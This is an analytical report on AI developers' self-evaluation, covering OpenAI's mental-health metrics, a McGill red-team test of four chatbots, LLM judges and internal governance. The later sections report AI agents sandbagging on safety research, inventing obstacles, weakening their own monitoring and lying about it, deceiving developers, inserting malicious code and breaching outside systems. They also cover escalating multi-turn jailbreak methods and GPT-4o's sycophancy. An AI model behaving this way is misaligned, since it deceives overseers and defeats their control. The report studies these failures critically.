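Laws that require developers to publish frameworks have left these choices with the developers. When OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit new Californian and European rules, it said its Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" for how it defines the most serious risks.

### Ordinary harm to users

Neither the death of one teenager nor 500 suicides would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. The definition is reasonable for a framework about catastrophes, and OpenAI notes that it deals with many lesser harms elsewhere in its safety work. But a regulator who read only the framework would learn almost nothing about how ChatGPT treats a distressed user.

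Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, make the same complaint about OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The companies' frameworks cover dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, while Canada's online safety bill, C-34, covers harms such as encouraging a child to self-harm. Canada has had a voluntary code for generative AI since 2023, but none of the four companies has signed it.

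Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, examined the technical documents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They found little about how the companies protect individual users, and no company's website named anyone accountable for responsible AI. OpenAI discussed emotional dependency and Google discussed child safety tests, while DeepSeek's documents did not mention user rights. Because they relied on public documents, they could not tell whether a company did more than the documents described.

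The framework also leaves out OpenAI's threshold for calling the police, another standard that the company sets for itself. OpenAI lowered the threshold after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Steel and colleagues.

### Singhal's distinction between safety and security

Singhal, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that what developers call safety is closer to security. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. In computer security, by contrast, a system's owner writes a policy that specifies which of the system's possible states are authorised, then tries to keep the system out of the others.

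| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | The risk that society will tolerate | A policy that the owner writes |
| Scope | The whole system, including its users and their foreseeable misuse | A boundary, often around a single component |
| Stopping point | The remaining risk is tolerable to society | The system meets criteria that the owner chose |

Developers' frameworks fall mostly in the right-hand column, so a company could follow its framework fully while its product remained unsafe in actual use. Singhal's "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because its makers have trained a conscience into it. That conscience may itself be based on the company's perspective, since Anthropic asks its model Claude, when uncertain, to consider how "a thoughtful senior Anthropic employee" would react.

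If ChatGPT followed OpenAI's guide to suicidal conversations perfectly, it would stay within a boundary that OpenAI itself set. That wouldn't show that the public accepts the number of crises the guide allows ChatGPT to mishandle, because nobody has asked the public.

This is an argument about definitions, and a developer might still draw its boundary exactly where society would, or more strictly. What society tolerates is also hard to determine. A legislature, a jury and a group of bereaved parents would probably give very different answers about how many missed crises are acceptable. Singhal proposes that universities, industry and government study the effects of AI together, with experts and non-experts deliberating, but this might not produce a number either.

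Singhal does establish a lack of outside consent. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes two relevant tests from political theory. The first is whether the people bound by an authority could reasonably accept the reasons for its decisions, and the second is whether they have a practical way to challenge those decisions. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's crisis trigger can complain, leave or sue, but has no right to a review by anyone outside OpenAI. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and rates developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design, but no one else has rated them, and Rost presents the resulting patterns as hypotheses.

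### Whether outsiders could write better standards

The defenders answer that outsiders don't know enough to write the standard, though regulators manage to in some fields. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and Rost rates the agency's accountability as strong. But most of those devices do one narrow job, and none used generative AI, so the agency's record is little evidence of whether it could write a standard for a chatbot.

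Outside specialists may do better than regulators. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, by the evaluation company Forum AI, describes turning interviews with experts into written standards for AI answers about the news. When two experts applied the standards separately, their agreement was 0.83 and 0.69 on two measures of source quality and 0.72 on neutrality (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This suggests that outsiders can write standards that other experts apply fairly consistently, at least for news. However, Forum AI has an interest in reporting this, and consistency doesn't prove that a standard is right.

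Testing by insiders also has gaps. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers test their systems with a typical adult in mind because most testers are adult technical professionals. A prompt that a security researcher recognises as manipulation may look like ordinary conversation to a child. Outsiders have written design codes for children, including one in the UK. Williams and Scurrell find nothing equivalent for older people, who often still control their money and medical care while their ability to judge an AI system declines.

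The defenders' answer also confuses two kinds of knowledge. OpenAI knows better than any regulator how many crises its detector catches at each setting. But its engineers have no special knowledge of how many needless interventions are worth accepting to catch one crisis, and that ratio determined the right threshold in the earlier example. A public body could set the ratio and leave the detector to OpenAI.

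### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

In *self-evaluation*, a company measures its own system. OpenAI's October 2025 report on sensitive conversations is an unusually detailed example. OpenAI wrote taxonomies of good and bad responses, reviewed its definitions with outside clinicians, retrained the model and measured the change in three ways.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
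|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in substandard responses in real use (OpenAI's estimate) | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

If 0.15% of weekly users still showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in February 2026, when OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users, that would be 1.35 million people a week.

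The three measures of improvement don't all use the same baseline. OpenAI compared the new model with the August version of GPT-5 in its estimates from real use and its automated tests. The clinicians, who reviewed more than 1,800 responses, compared it with GPT-4o, an older model, so their smaller percentages can't be used to check the other results.

The automated scores show the largest gains and should be treated with the most caution. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded responses against OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it exaggerates the next model's improvement. Suppose two models each fail 10% of all conversations, with unrelated failures. A test made only from the old model's failures would give the old model 0% and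 the new one about 90%, although both fail equally often overall.

The addendum allows a partial check, because OpenAI also ran two older self-harm tests. Failures fell by 47% and 44% on those, compared with 90% and 95% on the new tests of mental health and emotional reliance. The choice of test conversations may explain part of the difference. But OpenAI had aimed the update at the subjects of the new tests, so the model may have improved more there. Nobody can separate the two explanations using the published figures.

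The clinicians' agreement of 71–77% is also weaker than it sounds, because two people who rate at random will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If each clinician called half the responses desirable, chance would produce 50% agreement, and an observed 74% would give a kappa of 0.48. If each called 70% desirable, kappa would be 0.38. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair". An automated score of 92% therefore means that OpenAI's graders passed 92% of the answers. Clinicians, who often disagree, might approve a different share.

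Readers could not check much of the rest. OpenAI gave no absolute failure rate for real conversations, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. It published a few sample answers but neither the full taxonomies nor the test conversations. It did not say how many crises its detector misses, or whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response. It also did not say whether the clinicians who wrote ideal answers were the same ones who rated the model's answers. It did not report whether fewer users came to harm.

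Still, OpenAI published unfavorable results that a company determined to look good could have left out. In its addendum, the new model scores slightly worse on one test of extremist content. On a set of factual questions, the model's accuracy falls from 46% to 44%, and its rate of made-up answers rises from 49% to 52%.

### Independent tests of four chatbots

The most systematic outside comparison comes from McGill University in Canada, where Steel and colleagues attacked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI in May and June 2026. They call the work an audit, but in this report's terms it is independent testing because they had no access to non-public information.

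They wrote ten harmful objectives, such as getting self-harm advice for someone who presents as a teenager, covering six of the seven kinds of harm in Bill C-34. They left out child sexual abuse material for legal reasons. An AI model played the attacker in English and in French, starting from a harmless topic and escalating over as many as 20 turns. A second model, made by a company outside the four, scored each reply:

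$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{convincing} + \text{specific} - 2}{8}$$

"Refused" is rated 1 or 0, and the other two ratings run from 1 to 5. An attack counted as successful if any reply scored at least 0.75, for example with two ratings of 4. Where they could, the researchers tested both the consumer website and the developer interface (API), which other companies use to build on the model.

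| Product | Attacks that succeeded through the API | Attacks that succeeded on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | about 7% |
| Meta AI | Not available | 5% |

In total, 145 of 420 attacks (35%) succeeded. (The figure for Claude's website follows from that total and the other rates.) Steel and colleagues conclude that the differences come from what companies choose to build, since two of the four resisted nearly everything. They can't tell whether extra safeguards or a different model made ChatGPT's website safer than the API, because the website mostly served a smaller model than the one they tested through the API.

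The self-harm results are directly relevant to the lawsuits. ChatGPT's website offered a crisis resource in 6 of 12 self-harm conversations, and Claude's did in 11 of 12. Gemini's offered none in 7 of 12. Meta AI usually blocked the conversation before a referral could matter. Across all products, 3 of the 49 self-harm conversations with a referral also contained the harmful material in full. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times is therefore weak evidence about what else it told him.

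The tests also show that one good result can easily mislead. In 27% of the combinations of product, access route, language and objective, repeated attempts produced both a success and a failure, although some of that variation came from the attacker, which wrote new prompts each time. Google released a new Gemini model partway through the tests. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time on the new model and 58% on the old one, which is no real change. Google could truthfully have reported that safety was unchanged, even though successful self-harm attacks fell from 10 in 12 to 4 in 12 and successful cyberbullying attacks rose from 1 in 6 to 6 in 6.

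The study's attacker behaves like a determined person who knows some tricks, so the 38% figure does not measure how often an ordinary user meets harmful content. Results for many of the separate categories rest on only six or twelve conversations. The researchers also did not count harmless requests that a product wrongly blocked. They argue that companies already have a reason to avoid excessive caution, because annoyed users leave. That argument is less convincing once lawsuits give companies a reason to be more cautious. Meta AI's strong score came partly from a filter that often stopped conversations at a harmless opening message and locked the account for 24 hours.

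The Canadian results do not refute OpenAI's score of 91% on suicide and self-harm, because the two groups tested different models, months apart, with different conversations and definitions of failure. The Canadian work adds a comparison between companies under one standard that none of them wrote. Its commercial API calls cost about $42, so expense does not explain why such comparisons are rare.

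Outside tests can also support a developer's claims. Anthropic had reported that people spent 4,720 hours attacking its "constitutional classifiers", filters that screen prompts and answers, without finding a method that worked universally. Steel and colleagues say their results for Claude are consistent with this. But the support is weak, because they attribute Claude's resistance to the model's own refusals and recorded no blocks by the filter in their 60 conversations on the website.

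### AI models as judges

Both OpenAI and the Canadian researchers relied on AI models to grade answers. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested how well such models judge psychological safety. They used 3,000 messages that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had written in simulated conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. A model from each company graded all 3,000, including those from its own family, and a psychologist graded a small sample.

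Keeman and Keeman conclude that a grader which shares a vendor's training also shares the vendor's blind spots and its preference for its own work. Their main evidence is that Gemini scored its own family's messages 0.99 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 5, than the other two judges did. But GPT-5 and Claude each scored their own families' messages 0.12 points lower than the other judges did, so on these figures only one of the three judges favoured its own family.

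That comparison mixes favouritism with general leniency, since Gemini was lenient towards everyone. The published averages allow a rough correction, assuming that the three sets of 1,000 messages count equally and that all three premiums were calculated in the same way.

| Judge | Gap from the other judges, all messages | Own family's messages | Rivals' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +0.70 | +0.99 | +0.56 |
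| GPT-5 | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Claude | −0.64 | −0.12 | −0.89 |

Compared with how it treated rivals, Gemini favoured its own family by about 0.4 points. Claude, the strictest judge overall, favoured its own by about 0.8, and GPT-5 did not favour its own. This doesn't prove that Claude was biased, because its family's messages may have been better in ways that only Claude's scores reflected. But it does show that which judge appears to favour itself depends on the calculation. In absolute terms, Gemini gave its own family lower marks than it gave rivals, though by a smaller margin than the other judges did.

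The data on blind spots don't support the conclusion well. All three judges tended to reward hollow warmth as if it were empathy, and agreement on empathy was the lowest of any quality measured (alpha of 0.24). If every vendor's model has the same weakness, using a rival's model as the judge won't fix it. Gemini's worst single mistake also helped a competitor, because it gave full marks to a reply by Anthropic's model that failed to escalate when a user had the means of self-harm in hand.

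The judges were much better at identifying whether a conversation involved a crisis, with an alpha of 0.80. This suggests that a company can use AI more safely to find worrying conversations than to certify that its chatbot answered them well. OpenAI's 97% score for emotional reliance rates the chatbot's answers, on a subject where warmth and good care are easy to confuse.

The human evidence behind all this is limited. One psychologist, who had helped design the test, supplied the ratings, and only about 11 of them concerned how a model handled a crisis. Keeman and Keeman also released their own judge, trained on a weighted blend of the three judges' scores. They acknowledge that it beats each of the three by construction, because they measured it against that blend.

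Their work also raises a question about the Canadian study, which used a Qwen model as its grader. Qwen is independent of the four companies, but that does not by itself make it a good judge. Keeman and Keeman tried two small Qwen models as judges and found that both missed nearly every failure. They think models in the same family tend to share this weakness. The Canadian results probably stand, because the researchers used a much larger Qwen model for a different task, and human editors who reviewed the graded transcripts found few errors.

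### Who gains from a good result

A *self-benefiting evaluator* is a person or organization that benefits through pay, equity or future business when a system passes. Many employees of AI developers fit this description, though not all of their incentives favor a pass.

- Pay: a bonus tied to launches or usage rewards a tester for finding nothing that would cause a delay.
- Equity: shares gain from a successful release, but they also fall after a scandal. An employee with shares has good reason to prevent a visible disaster and much less reason to look for a harm that builds up slowly and that nobody can trace to the company.
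- Deadlines: a fixed launch date limits how much anyone can test. The tester may report every finding honestly and still miss the fault that a longer test would have found.
- Careers: a manager who wants to ship may decide who gets promoted. Colleagues see the cost of a delayed launch, while an accident that never happened earns nobody any credit.

Williams and Scurrell go further and call self-evaluation "structurally incapable" of ensuring safety. They say companies design tests to confirm that a product is ready for launch and put off looking for harms that develop slowly. Their evidence includes a rise in the incidents counted by Stanford's AI Index, from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025, and the laws that require outside checks in aviation, medicines and financial auditing. More people used AI over those years, so incidents could have risen even if testing had improved. The legal requirements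 in the other industries show that legislators chose not to rely on self-evaluation there. Neither piece of evidence shows whether AI developers' evaluators reach biased results.

To find bias, a researcher would need to compare results with and without the incentive. The researcher could have the company and outsiders run the same test on the same version of a model, or check whether a company's results improve as launch approaches or whether it relaxes a threshold just when a model is about to fail it. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite shows that it could relax a threshold in this way, but the accounts in Axios and Fortune name no model that needed the change.

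Two disputes already described suggest that pressure on a company may affect its decisions after the evaluators have finished. In the Raine case, plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled staff who wanted more testing, and in the Tumbler Ridge case, that they overruled staff who wanted to call the police. If those accounts are right, the staff closest to the evidence said what they thought and people above them made the decision that helped the company, so removing the staff's shares would not have changed either outcome.

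### What each premise establishes

The first premise is true of every framework described here. It means that no outside body has agreed to the risk the company accepts, though the standard may still be strict. Honest measurement wouldn't answer this complaint, because an accurate score against OpenAI's taxonomy doesn't show whether the taxonomy is right.

When a company evaluates itself, outsiders have to trust it about anything it doesn't publish. This would be true even if a regulator wrote the standard and every tester had a fixed salary. Publishing more would help, but some of the most useful evidence, such as failure rates in real conversations, comes from records that a company can't simply put online.

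Showing that someone gains from a result establishes only that they have a motive to bias it. An assessor should therefore look hardest at matters of judgement, such as which tests to run and when to stop testing, because bias is easier to hide there than in arithmetic.

A conflict of interest lowers the value of a good result without making it false. Suppose an assessor thinks a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A disinterested tester passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. A tester with something to gain passes 99% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones. (All these figures are invented.)

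| | Chance the system is safe after a pass | Chance the system is safe after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterested tester | 83% | 6% |
| Tester who gains from a pass | 62% | 2% |

A pass from the second tester still raises the assessor's estimate from 50% to 62%, so it is useful evidence. A fail from that tester is stronger evidence against the system than a fail from the first, because the second tester had an incentive to pass it. By the same reasoning, an assessor can put more trust in OpenAI's admission that its new model made up more answers than in its claim of a 65% improvement. A pass from a tester who passed everything would not count against the system, but would leave the assessor's estimate at 50%.

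## Weighing internal safety teams and other internal reforms

A developer's own evaluators sometimes find that its products fall short. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI announced this the day before its conference for software developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The decision is evidence that internal reform can achieve something.

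### What insiders can see and do

OpenAI's staff could test GPT-6.1 Astra before release. On the day OpenAI cancelled it, the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra used fake identities to deceive developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. Both groups found dangerous behaviour, but only the findings of OpenAI's staff kept a model off the market. Outside testers with the same early access might have found the same faults, though OpenAI would still have had to act on them.

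Insiders also notice things that an outsider wouldn't know to look for. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) examines a problem that staff had seen in their own work: GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when they used it for safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when the description was improving AI's capabilities. An earlier model showed essentially no gap. OpenAI also found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, though it didn't find the exact cause. An outsider with only the finished product could have measured the gap but not traced when it appeared.

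The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, holds in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessment complements internal safety processes but cannot replace them, because internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and how they built them. Outsiders can confirm the company's results, try different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. The association acknowledges that confirmation is useful because outsiders who rerun a developer's tests often find subtle errors in how the developer ran or scored them.

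Its members are the companies that outsiders would assess, and it lets those companies decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. Still, most critics would accept its claim that outsiders can't replace a safety team.

### A safety team that can delay a launch

A safety team with the power to block releases tests a model against the company's standard before release and withholds approval until the product team fixes the problems found. The team's head usually reports to the chief executive, directly or through another executive, so the team keeps this power only as long as the chief executive respects it. The Raine family and British Columbia both allege that Altman overruled safety staff.

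A team also needs people and computing power. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing resources to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than humans. OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, according to Lawfare. Leike said the team had been struggling to get the computing power it needed.

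Gizmodo lists the departures that followed. Miles Brundage, who led work on OpenAI's readiness for very capable AI and later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, left in October 2024. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left about a year later. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo considers the successor to Superalignment.

Despite this turnover, OpenAI still had people in September 2026 who could find that a model was deceptive and persuade the company to cancel a launch. But a regulator who approves a developer's arrangements because of a particular team should not assume the team will exist a year later.

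### Internal audit

Someone inside the company can check whether the safety team does its job and whether management listens to it. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, proposes a permanent team that assesses how well the company manages risk. The team's head, the chief audit executive, would report to the board of directors, and senior management could not interfere with the team's work.

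Schuett points out that many directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. An executive whose career would benefit from a launch may play down its risks. Under his proposal, the chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that report.

An internal auditor could check whether anyone had counted false alarms from ChatGPT's crisis trigger, whether the clinicians' advice reached the person who set the threshold, and whether lawyers later changed the threshold. The auditor would tell the directors how the company chose the threshold, but wouldn't choose it.

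Schuett argues that internal auditors have two advantages over external ones. They work continuously, while an external audit usually covers a single point in time. They also have more access to sensitive information, which developers are reluctant to give outsiders, and they get to know the company's habits and culture. He wants developers to have both kinds of auditor. In a survey of 51 experts that he cites, 86% agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should have an internal audit team. Based on public information available in 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to have one.

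That may change as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public, since most listed companies have internal auditors. But a team set up mainly to check a company's accounts would not look at a chatbot's crisis trigger unless the board told it to. Schuett is mainly concerned with large-scale harm to people, so even a team built to his design might put off examining ordinary harms to individual users.

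Internal audit can also serve the company's legal interests. Schuett notes that following good governance practice may reduce a developer's legal risk. A board could set up an audit unit partly to show a court that the company was careful, and the unit might still do good work. However, a claimant could use the unit's memos against the company.

### Three lines of defence

Internal audit is one part of a wider arrangement that many companies use to divide responsibility for risk. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applies it to AI developers:

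- The first line consists of the research and product teams, which build the system and manage the risks it creates.
- The second line consists of specialists in risk and compliance, who help those teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions.
- The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the others and reports to the board.

The second line can contain the conflict that an assessor is looking for. Risk specialists and compliance lawyers may both challenge the product team over the crisis trigger. A risk specialist may say that it misses too many crises, while a lawyer may say that it should refer more users because referrals look good in court. An assessor who learns only that "the second line raised concerns" can't tell whether those concerns were about users' safety or the developer's liability.

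Banks have used the arrangement long enough to reveal its weaknesses. Product teams often have more to gain from profit than from caution. Risk staff grow close to the people they monitor or lack the expertise to challenge them. They also may not realise that they see only what the product team shows them. Schuett also quotes the complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

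He found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk. There is a little evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units did, but the survey was small and the finding is only about perceptions. The three lines existed before the 2007–2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it, though banks may have applied them badly. They became much more popular afterwards. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals, 75% said their organisation used them, but popularity is poor evidence that something works, especially when regulators recommend it.

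### Board committees and Anthropic's trust

A board safety committee is a small group of directors who review a company's safety decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has final approval over those decisions, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research, joined the committee in September 2026. He wrote at the time that rapidly accelerating AI capabilities carried a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. A director who believes this has a strong reason to use the committee's power.

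Without internal auditors, the committee depends on information from the executives it supervises. It is also likely to spend its time on catastrophic risks, so a decision about when ChatGPT shows a helpline number may never reach it.

Anthropic has gone further by changing who picks the directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) describes the arrangement set out in the filing for Anthropic's planned share sale. A single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of that majority. The trust's power has no end date, but the rules allow amendments.

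The trustees therefore don't profit from a launch in the way shareholders do, but their influence on any particular launch is indirect. They choose directors, and the directors can replace the chief executive. If trustees objected to how Claude handled users in distress, they could eventually choose directors who agreed with them, but the product would have been in use for months by then. The rule against holding stock also doesn't apply to the staff who test Claude.

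The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since removed its pledge to halt development. The trust already existed and did not prevent this. The trustees may have agreed with the change, since a company that stops alone might hand the lead to a less careful rival. But someone who relied on the pledge, expecting the trust to uphold it, would have been mistaken.

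### Whistleblowers

Protected whistleblowing lets employees report a danger, or a decision to ignore one, without losing their jobs or facing a lawsuit. They can report to someone inside the company or outside it, such as a regulator. Schuett suggests internal audit as a contact point, which would let employees bypass the managers who made the decision.

British Columbia's allegation that OpenAI's leaders overruled safety staff relies on whistleblowers. Nothing in OpenAI's safety framework or published test results would have revealed such a dispute. Employees can also report a lax standard or a test that somebody cut short, so whistleblowing can expose nearly any part of the conflict. But it depends on somebody noticing a problem and being brave enough to report it.

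A company can usually describe a disclosure as a breach of confidentiality. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI parted with three safety researchers, saying they had broken its policies on access to and handling of sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had been OpenAI's chief futurist until July, objected that the company had not explained enough, according to the Chinese technology outlet ifanr. He accepted that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but said the kind of information they had mishandled mattered a great deal. OpenAI may have had good reason to act, but neither outsiders nor other employees with something to report can tell whether it was protecting its technology or punishing a warning.

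### Findings that embarrass the company

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Four days later, it described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

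These reports count in OpenAI's favour because it published them even though competitors and claimants could use them against it. A fail is informative for the same reason when the tester has a stake in a pass.

The 19 incidents OpenAI has disclosed are weaker evidence of its candour than they first seem. Some involved outside organisations, which could have gone public themselves. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many incidents it has left out, so the 19 could be nearly all of its incidents or a small fraction.

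The study of poor performance on safety research is better evidence of candour. OpenAI's staff found the problem in their own work, and no outsider would have known if the company had kept quiet. OpenAI reported both the model's behaviour and that its own monitors had mostly missed it.

### The over-agreeable model of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model told users what they wanted to hear, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

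Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the people who tried the new version in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so it was weighing the testers' unease against favourable numbers. It relied on the numbers and launched the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

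The case is important because it concerns ordinary users rather than catastrophes. The testers had the access and knowledge that defenders of internal work emphasise, and they spoke up in time, but they lacked the power to hold back a release because of a concern they couldn't yet measure. OpenAI had also relied on what users liked as a sign of what was good for them, although a user in crisis may like an answer that makes the crisis worse. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check.

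OpenAI responded with an internal reform, promising to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when its measurements looked good. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits that promise but doesn't test it, because that model also scored badly on OpenAI's measurements. The test will come when experienced staff dislike a model that users love and that scores well on every measurement.

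### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

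Resignation letters are a biased sample, because people content with their company's safety work don't write them. Coxon's letter is harder to discount because two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported some of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so both had good reason to keep quiet. They spoke under their own names, which also suggests that Anthropic tolerates more open dissent than many companies would.

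Executives at both companies argue that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, since more capable models seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. Nolan points out that the consequences can be worse when such a model fails to follow them. Both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents, but OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

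David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October is more directly relevant to internal reform. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, so he knew the company's standard and the measurements it published. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He said this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing in scale as the systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

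Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working people who tried to make good choices, but said OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that Robinson thinks AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where careful planning and layers of backup keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster. 新智元 reports that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. If he is right, OpenAI's insiders lack some important knowledge that outsiders have.

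His essay also undermines the defenders' argument about speed. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the safeguards soon failed again. This time a monitor raised the alarm but did not stop the model, and two and a half hours passed before a person ended the training run. An outside auditor could not have reacted faster that day, but one who had inspected the system earlier might have asked why the alarm didn't stop the model automatically.

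OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are sensible responses to the failures Robinson described, but they do not address his complaint about the pace of launches. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier addresses that complaint better.

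According to ifanr, some readers of Robinson's essay demanded that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Disclosure would help, but it isn't obvious how shares affect a critic's credibility. Criticism is more credible from someone who still holds shares, because they lose money if it damages the company. A critic who has sold all their shares has less to lose by speaking, and may have waited until it was safe.

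Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI in February 2026 bears more directly on users' everyday interests. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT, where people had left an "archive of human candor", according to Tech Brew (2026). OpenAI promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. Hitzig feared that the promises would not last, because the business was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules". Her prediction doesn't show that OpenAI had broken either promise.

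### Whether safety staff should stay

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked people who prioritise safety to leave the leading developers. He argues in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026) that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledges that insiders have a real reason to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public. Bengio also has a stake in the matter, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit developing safer AI, and tells readers that it lacks people like them.

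Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI risks. His main complaint in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) is that competition pushes every leading developer to invest too little in safety, and that the public can't see how far the technology has advanced. He wants safety frameworks to meet minimum standards, with independent assessments to check that companies comply. He also describes a dilemma for colleagues who stayed, since less conscientious people may replace them if they leave, but they may contribute to enormous harm if they remain.

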